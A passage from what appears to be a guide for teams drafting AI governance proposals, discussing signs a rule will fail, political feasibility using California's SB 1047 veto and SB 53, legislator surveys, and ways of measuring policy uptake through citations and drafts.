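
### Signs that a rule will fail

Some drafts impose a duty without an agreed test for whether it has been met. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. The Commission refers companies to the Code of Practice instead, but a company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows official standards.

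A proposal that doesn't specify how to test a model usually has a word such as "appropriate" or "robust" where it should name a method. To check a draft for this problem, two technical members of the team can separately write down how they would test the same model and what result would count as a failure. If their answers differ, two companies would probably interpret the proposal differently too.

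In other drafts, the metric has replaced the goal, as happened when software developers treated the four-fifths rule as the legal definition of discrimination. A team may be making this mistake with compute if it spends an hour debating whether a threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and nobody mentions a harm. Another sign is that nobody can describe a case where the metric would be wrong. Every such metric is wrong in some cases, so the team has probably stopped looking for them.

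A deadline can also depend on technical work being finished in time. In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems to be ready by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. Legislators then postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The first of the standards appeared in October 2026.

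The warning sign is a draft that sets a date for the duty but no date, budget or responsible body for developing the method needed to meet it. One remedy is to start the duty a fixed period after the regulator publishes the method. This gives opponents a reason to delay the method, so the draft also needs a final date on which a simpler duty, such as disclosing whatever tests the company ran, begins if the regulator still hasn't published the method.

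The same arithmetic applies to treaties. Ansari cites one estimate that meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, the earliest the meters could be used to verify a treaty is between mid-2032 and early 2035.

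## Checking that a proposal is politically feasible

A technically sound rule can still fail if one official refuses to sign it. To judge political feasibility, a team has to name the people who would adopt and enforce its proposal and set a date by which they would have to act. For example, a team could investigate whether California's governor would sign a bill this year requiring companies to test large AI models. This matters more than whether people want companies to test their models, though it is harder to answer.

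### Six questions for the draft

| Question | What the team writes down for the testing duty | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree? | Every committee, chamber and official whose approval the duty needs, with dates | The legislature's rules and calendar |
| Who can block it? | Anyone who could stop or stall it, and the clause each of them dislikes | Interviews with staff, veto messages, testimony on past bills |
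| What legal authority exists? | The statute that lets a regulator demand test results, or the new power a bill must create | The team's lawyer |
| What can the agency enforce? | How many staff can judge a test, what access they have and what happens if a company refuses | Interviews with enforcement officials, agency budgets |
| Who bears the cost? | The cost to each company and agency, and how well organised those who pay are | The economist's estimate, lobbying records |
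| What else is on the agenda? | Competing bills, elections, budget deadlines and recent incidents | Committee schedules and reports |

No study has tested this list. A political scientist is the natural person to lead the work, but engineers are needed too. For example, if a company objects to the cost of a test, an engineer can say whether a cheaper one would be enough.

It helps to put rough numbers on the steps. Suppose a bill needs a committee, two chambers, a governor and then a budget, and each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded:

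0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

A team could hear encouraging things at every stage and still fail two times out of three.

### How far to trust the answers

Interviews with legislative staff are the best way to find unpublished objections. But staff have reasons to be polite and may not know what the final decision-maker thinks. Asking which clause they would delete usually gets a more useful answer than asking whether they like the bill.

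A vote count measures support exactly, but only for the version of the bill that legislators voted on. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reports that the state Senate first passed SB 53, an AI safety bill, by 37 votes to 0. When the bill returned from the Assembly with much heavier duties, the Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

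Comparing a draft with past bills shows which clauses attracted opposition, though few past AI bills are similar enough to the draft, and politics may have changed since. Surveys of legislators are the weakest of the four methods, because they measure general opinions and few legislators reply. Researchers have not compared how well these methods predict whether AI bills pass, so using at least two is safer.

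### The bill that California's governor vetoed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It aimed to prevent large AI models from causing "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and would have made developers liable in some circumstances (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). It would also have required developers to be able to turn off models they directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

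Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and made three main objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. It ignored whether a system made critical decisions or operated in a high-risk setting. It also lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

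Newsom vetoed the bill but was open to regulation. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only law might be justified if it rested on "empirical evidence and science". According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the senator replied that leading AI experts had helped craft the bill and that the veto left developers of the most powerful systems without binding restrictions. Evidently, technical expertise wasn't enough, because the governor also had to trust the experts.

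California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it, so counting legislators' votes was not enough to judge whether the bill was feasible. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but the legislature has not done so for more than four decades.

### The governor's own experts

When Newsom announced the veto, he said he was working with leading researchers on guardrails for AI. He asked three people to lead a report: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley.

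*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) was in effect the work of a small core team with many consultants. It lists 23 contributors: three leaders, two lead writers, five senior advisers and a writing and editing group of 13. Another 24 people, including computer scientists, lawyers and policy specialists, reviewed a draft dated 18 March 2025. The leaders then collected wider feedback through a form and published the final version on 17 June, with a chapter on the criticisms and the resulting changes.

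The writers drew on published research, simulations and historical cases, including the early internet, consumer products and energy policy. They argued that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so policymakers need to consider more kinds of evidence than are used in medicine, where randomised trials often come first. They neither supported nor opposed any bill. In their eight principles, they favoured public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation, reporting of harmful incidents and thresholds that officials can revise.

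Fortune (2024) reported that Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and that her AI startup had raised $230 million. Both facts are reasons to check the group's conclusions for bias towards industry. They may also have made the group's support for mandatory disclosure more persuasive to people who had shared her objections to SB 1047.

### From the working group's report to SB 53

Wiener amended SB 53 the month after the final report appeared (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The table compares SB 1047 as passed, SB 53 as signed, and the report's eight principles.

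| Provision | SB 1047 | Working group's principles | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Fit thresholds to the policy's goal and plan to revise them | More than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. A state agency advises on updates |
| Safety plans | Write a safety protocol, follow it and publish an edited copy | Require public information on safety practices | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models |
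| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | Encourage outside evaluation and protect evaluators | No compulsory audit |
| Incidents | Report to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Create a reporting system | Report to the Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protect them | Protected |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable, and a way to shut models down | No such principle | Neither duty |
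| Companies that rent out computing power | Must check on certain customers | No such principle | No duty |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | No such principle | None. The Attorney General enforces the law |

The legislative record shows that officials used the report. In its analysis of the July text, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that one amendment implemented the group's recommendations on outside assessment by requiring yearly audits, which would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. In *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also wrote that the finished law adopts key elements of the report.

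The report's effect on the law's content is harder to show. Published safety plans, incident reporting and whistleblower protection all match the report's principles, but SB 1047 already had them. SB 53 also included whistleblower protection in February 2025, before the working group had published a draft. In September, legislators removed the audits, which had come from both SB 1047 and the report. The clearest difference between the two bills is that Wiener left some of SB 1047's provisions out of SB 53, which the report did not recommend.

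### Other explanations for the signature

SB 53 may have succeeded because it required less of developers than SB 1047. It has no general duty to withhold a dangerous model, no shutdown requirement and no new regulator. Yet it does little to meet two of the governor's stated objections to the earlier bill. It still selects models by training compute, and a revenue test limits its heaviest duties to even fewer companies. Its scope still doesn't depend on whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. Newsom may have found a crude threshold acceptable once the duties attached to it were lighter. A team that had taken his veto message literally would have redesigned the bill's scope and perhaps kept the liability provisions.

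Company support is another possible explanation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google thanked Newsom for the veto. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Large developers had already promised to publish safety policies, so a law requiring this added little burden for them and imposed the same duty on their competitors. The removal of audits fits this explanation better than it fits the idea that legislators were following the report.

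National politics had changed too. In his veto message, Newsom pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. By September 2025, President Trump had revoked the executive order behind much of the federal work on AI safety, and Congress had rejected a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. In his signing statement, Newsom stressed the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill (MultiState, 2025), so California was less likely to be acting alone.

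All of these changes happened in the same year, so we can't tell from one case how much each one mattered. The lighter duties were probably necessary, since nothing suggests that Newsom would have signed SB 1047 with a report attached. The report most plausibly helped by giving Wiener principles from experts the governor had chosen, which made the bill harder to dismiss as unscientific. Other teams can copy that only if an official asks for their advice.

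### What state legislators told researchers

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. About 65 percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Democrats and Republicans differed more on methods, with 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans choosing formal government regulation.

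In a survey of 129 legislators, both parties ranked academics and think tanks second among seven groups to consult on AI's ethical and social effects, and third on security and competitiveness. That is encouraging for a team of technical and social scientists, but the survey is weak evidence of how legislators would vote. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 9 points overall and about 15 for the 43 or so Democrats. The 2 percent response rate is a bigger problem, because legislators who answer a survey on AI may be unusually interested in it. The survey also included nobody from California or Texas, and it predates ChatGPT.

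The same researchers studied debates over AI laws in three states, using votes and testimony.

| Law | What it required | Vote | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Public access to documents about the tools | Unanimous | Sponsors dropped a demand that tools be free of bias, and bail insurers supported the bill |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021: AI in hiring | First notice and consent, then reports on applicants' race | Support from both parties, then some Republican opposition | The second law demanded more and concerned race |
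| Colorado, 2021: insurance | Insurers test for discrimination and report | Party line | Civil rights and consumer groups faced the insurance industry, and no academics testified |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | A pause on new purchases by police and schools | Some Republican support | Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it |

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that academic witnesses can help a bill win support from both parties. But the two Colorado laws also differed in other ways, since one restricted public bodies and the other regulated an established industry with many lobbyists. Because the researchers chose only laws that passed, the cases show little about why bills fail.

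Bail insurers stood to lose business if courts used risk scores to release more defendants, and the head of their trade association helped to draft the Idaho bill. A team that assumes every company will resist regulation could miss an ally like this, though it should also ask what the ally hopes to gain.

### What state AI committees worry about

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compare the risks in reports from AI committees in 18 states with a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 research documents. They treat the catalogue as representing human-computer interaction (the study of how people use technology) and related fields.

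| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Systems that work less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |

The committees wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks, and many of their recommendations were vague. Industry was also heavily represented. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

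The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the catalogue consists of documents written to classify AI risks. Still, a team that justifies its testing duty only by the danger of weapons would raise a subject that just three of the 18 reports mention. It would probably do better to start with transparency, which half of them already discuss, and then explain why the results companies disclose should include weapons tests.

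### An instrument that measures emphasis

A team might hope to use software for some of this work. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores policy texts from 0 to 100 on safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They developed it from 24 expert interviews and 91 policies, then tried it on 883 more.

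The tool divides a text into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model turns each passage, and each of 31 criteria such as "whistleblower protections", into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a passage p and a criterion c, their similarity is:

similarity = (p · c) / (|p| × |c|)

For each criterion, the tool keeps the highest similarity that any passage reaches, then combines these values using fixed weights. Testing counts for 25 percent of the safety score, so a draft that gets 60 on testing and 50 on the other safety criteria has a safety score of 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 50 = 52.5.

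This score measures how closely the text matches a subject. Carvão and colleagues warn that it doesn't distinguish a clause that promotes something from one that restricts or exempts it, so "developers must hire an auditor" and "developers need not hire an auditor" could get similar scores. The calculation also leaves out votes, opponents, budgets and the governor's opinion. SB 1047 and SB 53 cover many of the same subjects, so a similarity score would be a poor way to predict which one Newsom would veto.

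The tool is more useful for finding past bills with a similar emphasis, which a person can then read. General chatbots aren't a simple substitute, because their scores tend to reflect only a bill's main subject. The tool scored the EU's Digital Markets Act 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, given the same criteria, scored it 100 and 2.5.

### How much evidence to wait for

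Newsom's demand for evidence is part of a wider dispute. In July 2025, Bommasani and 19 other scholars argued in the journal *Science* that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and help produce more of it. Bommasani explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that governments could encourage companies to disclose how they reduce risks, have outsiders test models before release, and protect researchers who test in good faith. He acknowledged that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation.

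This approach is most justified when a rule is expensive or hard to reverse. A ban on releasing certain models could destroy a lot of value if the tests behind it measured the wrong thing. Legislators who disagree about AI's dangers may also be able to agree on what they need to find out.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, had already criticised an earlier article by 17 of the same scholars. Casper and colleagues value evidence but argue that the available evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to reveal, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 scholars had business ties that the article did not list.

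Casper and colleagues' solution relies on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how developers work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but Casper and colleagues see it as a reason to adopt process regulation, which generates evidence. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, risk assessments and incident reports.

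By mid-2025 the two sides wanted mostly the same measures, several of which are in SB 53. They differ mainly over what to do when evidence stays weak. Casper and colleagues seem to underestimate the cost when they call the harm from a little extra paperwork "practically negligible". Their description is fair for a registration form, but independent assessment requires qualified assessors, and California's legislators thought the industry would need until 2030. None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues reviewed in February 2025 fully required independent assessment.

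The distinction suggests phasing in the testing duty. The law could require companies to run tests and report the results now, and let a regulator stop a release once there is evidence that the tests predict real danger. It should also name who decides whether the evidence is good enough and set a deadline for that decision.

### Whether feasible proposals end up weak

A team that anticipates objections may remove every demanding clause before anyone has objected, so legislators never see what the technical evidence supports. California ended up without compulsory audits, although its own experts favoured outside evaluation. A weak law can also protect the practice it was meant to control. In Illinois, one legislator worried that merely notifying job applicants would give employers cover to use AI without reducing discrimination. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some agreement on mild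 rules is a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party expects stricter rules to follow and the other hopes to prevent them.

On the other hand, SB 1047 had stronger provisions but never became law. Illinois took its second step two years later, when it added the reporting duty. Some concessions even improve a draft. Idaho's original bill required proof that risk scores were free of bias, and critics doubted that anyone could provide it. Opening the tools to inspection instead won more votes, and officials could carry it out.

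These cases are too few to show whether mild laws usually lead to stronger ones or block them. A sensible precaution is to write the full proposal first and record each concession beside it, with a technical member's estimate of what the proposal would lose. The team should also agree on the minimum it will accept. For the testing duty, it could accept a later start for audits but insist that companies report how much effort went into each test, because a test score means little without that information. The team can publish the full version in its position paper and offer the shorter one to legislators.

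### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in *Transformer*, describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect others.

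Both chambers and the president must approve each of the three bills, and in practice most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The bills therefore need support from both parties, but Transformer reports only one Republican backer for the SAFE AI Act. The president could also veto a bill. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, and his administration has tried to block such laws. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed.

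The bills would create the legal authority that is now missing, but enforcement would depend on hiring. Approval before release requires enough expert staff to judge each model quickly, and placing evaluators inside companies requires even more. Developers would bear most of the cost under the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, so they have the strongest reason to oppose those two. The FRONTIER Act looks easiest to pass because it sets no binding standards, but its power to block models could still attract opposition like that to SB 1047.

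Timing could matter even after a vote, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, a month before the next presidential term begins.

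## Working with policymakers and measuring uptake

Once a team knows who could adopt its proposal, it has to get their attention. A few randomised trials have tested ways of reaching officials. Later, the team's funder will ask whether the work made any difference. The usual way to measure uptake is to count citations in policy documents, which works better for advisory reports than for laws.

### A randomised trial in the US Congress

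Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of a way to get Congress to use more research. They assigned 96 congressional offices at random to a control group or to a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which concentrated on child and family policy. The programme had four main steps:

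1. Programme staff met each office to ask what it was working on and what evidence it needed.
2. They recruited researchers who knew those subjects and trained them in how Congress works, how to explain research and what the lobbying rules allow.
3. They matched a group of researchers with each office and ran meetings between them.
4. The researchers answered the office's requests, for example for a fact sheet, testimony or comments on the wording of a bill. The long-term aim was for offices to keep calling them with new questions.

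Offices in the control group received publicly available resources based on research, roughly what a legislator gets when a team emails its report to everyone. The trial also randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to a standard training course.

Over the next six months, the offices introduced 405 child and family bills, 108 of which contained language about research. About 77 percent of the programme offices introduced at least one bill with research language, compared with about 54 percent of the control offices. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference is around 11 offices. The groups had not differed in the six months before the trial, and programme offices were no more likely than control offices to introduce child and family bills in general.

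Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024) describes this result as 23 percent more bills, but the trial compared the share of offices with at least one such bill. An office with one bill counted the same as an office with ten.

Staff in the programme offices also rated research 7 percent more valuable for understanding issues. They did not clearly value it more for deciding what a policy should contain, the use that matters most to a team proposing a specific rule. Researchers in the programme learned more about the lobbying rules and kept up their contact with policymakers, while contact fell in the control group.

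These results are encouraging, but they concern the wording of bills, not whether Congress passed them. The coding was also generous, since a bill could count if it only called for a study. A bill that ordered an agency to study dangerous AI models would have qualified even if the other duties it imposed made no technical sense. Crowley and Scott, who designed the trial, also helped to develop the programme. Unlike child policy, AI policy has a group of very large companies with a direct interest in every clause.

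The programme takes a lot of researchers' time. According to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, an earlier pilot with ten congressional offices produced 79 requests for evidence, or about eight per office. If a typical request takes four hours, a team working with two offices would need about 64 hours. A team of four could manage two offices, but probably not ten.

### Trials with mayors and state legislators

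*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Brazil that measured adoption directly. The researchers told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters than those of mayors who weren't told.

A short briefing changed policy there without any lasting relationship. But reminder letters are cheap, a mayor can order them without a legislature, and few people would lobby against them. A duty to test AI models has none of these advantages. The parts of a governance proposal most like the letters are those one official can carry out alone, such as adding a question about testing to a government purchasing form. A team could reasonably offer those parts in a short email and save its meetings for the rest.

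*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a service that connects US state legislators with researchers. The trial measured how legislators used research in public discourse, which is even further from adoption than the wording of a bill.

### Whether relationships matter more than translation

In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) conclude from two case studies that research on AI's social side gets into governance through meaningful relationships, and that "translating" findings for policymakers is not enough. Researchers often hear that they should translate, which usually means writing shorter documents in plainer words. Oduro, Marwick and colleagues argue that this advice overlooks how complicated policymaking is.

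Three of the four researchers work at Data & Society, which helps run the *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*, a network for building such relationships. The network connects more than 500 scholars, practitioners and government leaders, matches officials with experts and helps them respond quickly to policy developments. The fourth researcher, Erie Meyer, was chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and sits on the network's steering committee. She says that in more than ten years of government work she had never had such access to top researchers. Her testimony is good evidence that an official found the contact useful, but not that the contact changed any rule.

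The congressional trial partly supports Oduro and colleagues. Both groups of offices had access to research, and the group that also met researchers wrote more of it into bills. But the programme combined meetings with training, matching and a discussion of each office's needs, so any of these could explain the result. The trial measured outcomes after about six months, which is too soon to test whether lasting relationships work better than brief ones. Case studies can follow a relationship for years, but they have no control group. A better test would be to give every office one meeting with a suitable expert, then randomly assign half the offices to monthly contact over two years.

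Legislators say they want more contact with academics. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policy, one participant said, "It would be great if academics contacted us more." Participants hoped that closer links with universities would make them less dependent on lobbyists. But they all considered creating and expanding independent research agencies the most effective and feasible solution. Unlike a personal relationship, an agency is still there when a staff member changes jobs. A team without one can at least get to know two people in each office.

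Public consultations are open to teams that know nobody in government. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey (2024) write about AI consultations in the UK and Canada as researchers facing more of them. They find that consultations create opportunities for experts, but that the experts' role is often ambivalent. Even if officials ignore a written submission, it puts a dated copy of the team's idea on the public record.

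### How a database finds policy citations

Overton, the database used for the earlier finding on disciplinary diversity and policy citations, collects documents that governments, think tanks and other bodies publish for policymakers. Its software scans each document for possible references, extracts details such as the title and year, and searches for a match in Crossref, a register of scholarly works. If it finds one, it records the work's DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals give their articles.

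*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 17.5 million documents in Overton as of June 2025. Only 7.7 percent contained a scholarly reference that the software could find. The share depends heavily on who published the documents.

| Publisher | Share of all documents | Documents with at least one scholarly reference |
|---|---|---|
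| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Other, such as collections of clinical guidelines | 0.3% | 68.3% |

A think tank's report and a ministry's report each count as one policy document. A citation from a team's own think tank can therefore look like uptake even if nobody in government has read the paper. Anyone using citation counts to measure uptake should separate government documents from the rest and remove citations by the team's host institution.

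The database also misses a good deal of uptake. Murat and colleagues found that documents about law and politics were among the least likely to cite research, so a team may have no citation even if its clause becomes law word for word. The software has difficulty matching works without a DOI, and many machine learning conference papers don't have one. It also works best on Western reference styles. English documents make up 67 percent of the database but contain 83 percent of the scholarly references it has found, probably in part because the software misses references in Japanese and Chinese.

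Even a correctly recorded citation may be weak evidence that a paper influenced a policy document. To train AI models to write policy briefs, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, looked for policy documents based on a single scientific paper. They started with about 140,000 pairs of a document and a paper it cited, taken from documents in Overton that cited no more than three papers. An AI model judged whether each document was centred on the cited paper, and only 639 pairs, fewer than one in 200, passed. The model also selected for quality, so the true share is probably higher, but most of these citations clearly did not show that the paper had shaped the document.

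### How often policy documents cite computer science

The best-known comparison between fields is *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024). They searched Overton for 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 in the Web of Science, a large index of research, and found that policy documents had cited 3.9 percent of them at least once.

| Field | Publications with a policy citation |
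|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.34% |
| Life and earth sciences | 5.96% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.72% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.93% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.62% |

Social science's figure in this comparison is about 13 times that of mathematics and computer science. This doesn't mean that adding a social scientist to a technical team would bring the same increase, because the lower figure includes pure mathematics and a lot of engineering that no ministry would have a reason to cite. The study was published in 2024, but its citation data end in June 2020, before ChatGPT made AI a policy topic for almost every government.

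By the study's count, policy documents had cited 4.4 percent of journal articles but only 0.4 percent of conference papers. Part of this gap reflects computer scientists' preference for conferences, but it is still a reason for a governance team to also publish its findings elsewhere.

Policy citations also take years to accumulate. Policy documents had cited 6.5 percent of the publications from 2010 but only 0.8 percent of those from 2019. A team that finds no citations 18 months after publishing has therefore learned very little about whether policymakers will use its work.

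These percentages are easy to misuse because they depend on the denominator. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy* (2022) used Scopus, another index of research, and found that policy documents in Overton had cited nearly 5 percent of items with a DOI. The share of documents that cite research has changed even more. In June 2020, Fang and colleagues found a scientific reference in 14.5 percent of Overton's 2.73 million documents, or about 400,000. Five years later the share had fallen to 7.7 percent, but the number of documents citing research had risen to about 1.35 million. Overton had added many government documents that cite no research, so the falling share doesn't show that governments lost interest in science.

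A paper's chance of being cited in policy documents also seems to depend on who wrote it. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025) studied citations by intergovernmental organisations. A paper's chance of a policy citation was above 10 percent if any co-author already had eight or more papers with policy citations, compared with an average of 0.71 percent across all journals. Well-connected authors may write more useful papers, or officials may turn to people they already know. Either way, a team could raise its expected number of policy citations by recruiting a famous co-author without improving its proposal.

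Newcomers may find AI policy more open than other subjects. According to an abstract in The Living Library, between 0.7 and 4.4 percent of authors typically accounted for 30 percent of the papers that intergovernmental organisations cited in a field. Citations were more spread out in data science and AI than in established fields such as climate modelling.

### Indirect citations and the countries they favour

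Research often reaches a government through someone else's report. *How does scientific research influence policymaking* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced links between research articles and nearly 10,000 policy documents about AI, looking for direct, indirect and reinforcing influence. It found that indirect influence was important and that intergovernmental organisations were the main intermediaries. For example, a ministry might cite a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that relied on a team's paper, and a search for citations of the paper alone would miss the ministry's use of it.

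A team can use this in planning as well as in evaluation. By briefing the staff who write an international report, the team may reach governments it would never meet. To find out whether it did, the evaluator has to search for documents that cite the report and check whether they use the team's contribution.

Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, analysed 1.2 million government documents that contained at least one reference. Most of the foreign evidence these documents cited came from the Global North, even when the citing government was in the Global South. In documents from African countries, 13 percent of references to policy sources were to national ones, compared with 73 percent in documents from a United Nations group of mainly Western European countries, excluding the United States.

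Some of this imbalance comes from the database, which holds more documents from Europe and the Americas. *How does research influence SDG policy in a global context?* found that 78 percent of the research cited in policy on the UN's development goals had authors only from the Global North, and it gives the same warning about that result. A funder should not compare a team in Nairobi with one in London by counting citations.

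Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger also found that 52 percent of the documents cited only policy sources, such as reports by agencies and think tanks, 24 percent cited only scholarly work, and 24 percent cited both. In total, 76 percent cited policy sources and 48 percent cited scholarly work. This is a modest argument for publishing the policy brief through an organisation that officials already read.

### Tracing influence when nobody cites the paper

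Evidence of influence on a law has to come mostly from drafts and the people involved. The easiest step for a team is to save a dated copy of every version of its proposal and record who received it and when. If a clause appears in a bill before the team sent it to anyone, the team did not put it there. By this check, the governor's experts can't take credit for the whistleblower clause in California's SB 53.

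The next step is to compare the wording. An evaluator can search each version of a bill for runs of, say, eight words that also appear in the team's draft, then look for the same words in older laws and in other groups' proposals. How much a match reveals depends on how unusual the wording is. Suppose the evaluator starts by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the team influenced a clause. If it did, there is a 60 percent chance that the clause would contain a particular phrase from the team's draft. If it didn't, an unusual phrase would turn up anyway 5 percent of the time. After finding the phrase, the chance that the team influenced the clause is:

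(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75

A stock phrase such as "reasonable safeguards" might appear in a policy document 40 percent of the time even if the research had no influence on it. Finding that phrase raises the chance that the research had an influence only from 20 to 27 percent. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why a single unusual phrase is stronger evidence of influence than several pages on the same subject.

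Interviews can fill in what documents leave out, particularly phone calls and ideas that officials rejected. The interviewer should start by asking where the clause came from, before mentioning the team, because people who know which answer is wanted tend to give it. Someone from outside the team should do the interviews and speak to at least one opponent of the bill, who has no reason to flatter its supporters.

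Surveys are more useful when a team works with many offices. In *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, Long, Green and colleagues surveyed 80 congressional staff about how they used and valued research, where they got information and how much contact they had with researchers. They also coded bills, which is sensible because staff may sincerely value research and still write bills without it.

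The hardest part of measuring uptake is working out what would have happened without the team. A legislator who already wanted a testing requirement may have looked for a team that agreed. An evaluator can compare the bill with similar bills in states where the team did no work, or compare clauses the team pressed for with clauses it left alone. A team with more interested offices than it can help could choose among them at random, as in the congressional trial. Random selection works poorly with few offices, though, because with five in each group, the gap that Crowley and colleagues found would amount to about one office.

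### Scoring one invented proposal

A scoring sheet puts this evidence in one place and makes it harder to report only the good news. Researchers can also use one to improve a draft before publication. University of Cambridge's *Policy recommendations in climate-related research often ‘an afterthought’* (2026) describes a review of policy recommendations in net zero research, some of which amounted to a "wish list". The review's lead author, Evangelos Danopoulos, suggests a tool called ECR-P to help researchers write better recommendations.

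Suppose the four-person team from the publication plan sends its policy brief to two state legislators in October 2027. The brief proposes that developers publish their scores on tests for dangerous abilities and the number of hours qualified testers spent on each test. It also proposes yearly audits. One legislator introduces a bill in February 2028, but the version the governor signs in September leaves out the audits. In December 2028, someone outside the team fills in the sheet below, using scores from 0 to 3.

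| Outcome | What earns a 3 | What the scorer finds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Dated drafts contain a clause that neither field would have written alone | The clause on testers' hours first appears the day after the computer scientist showed the law professor how scores rise with effort | 3 |
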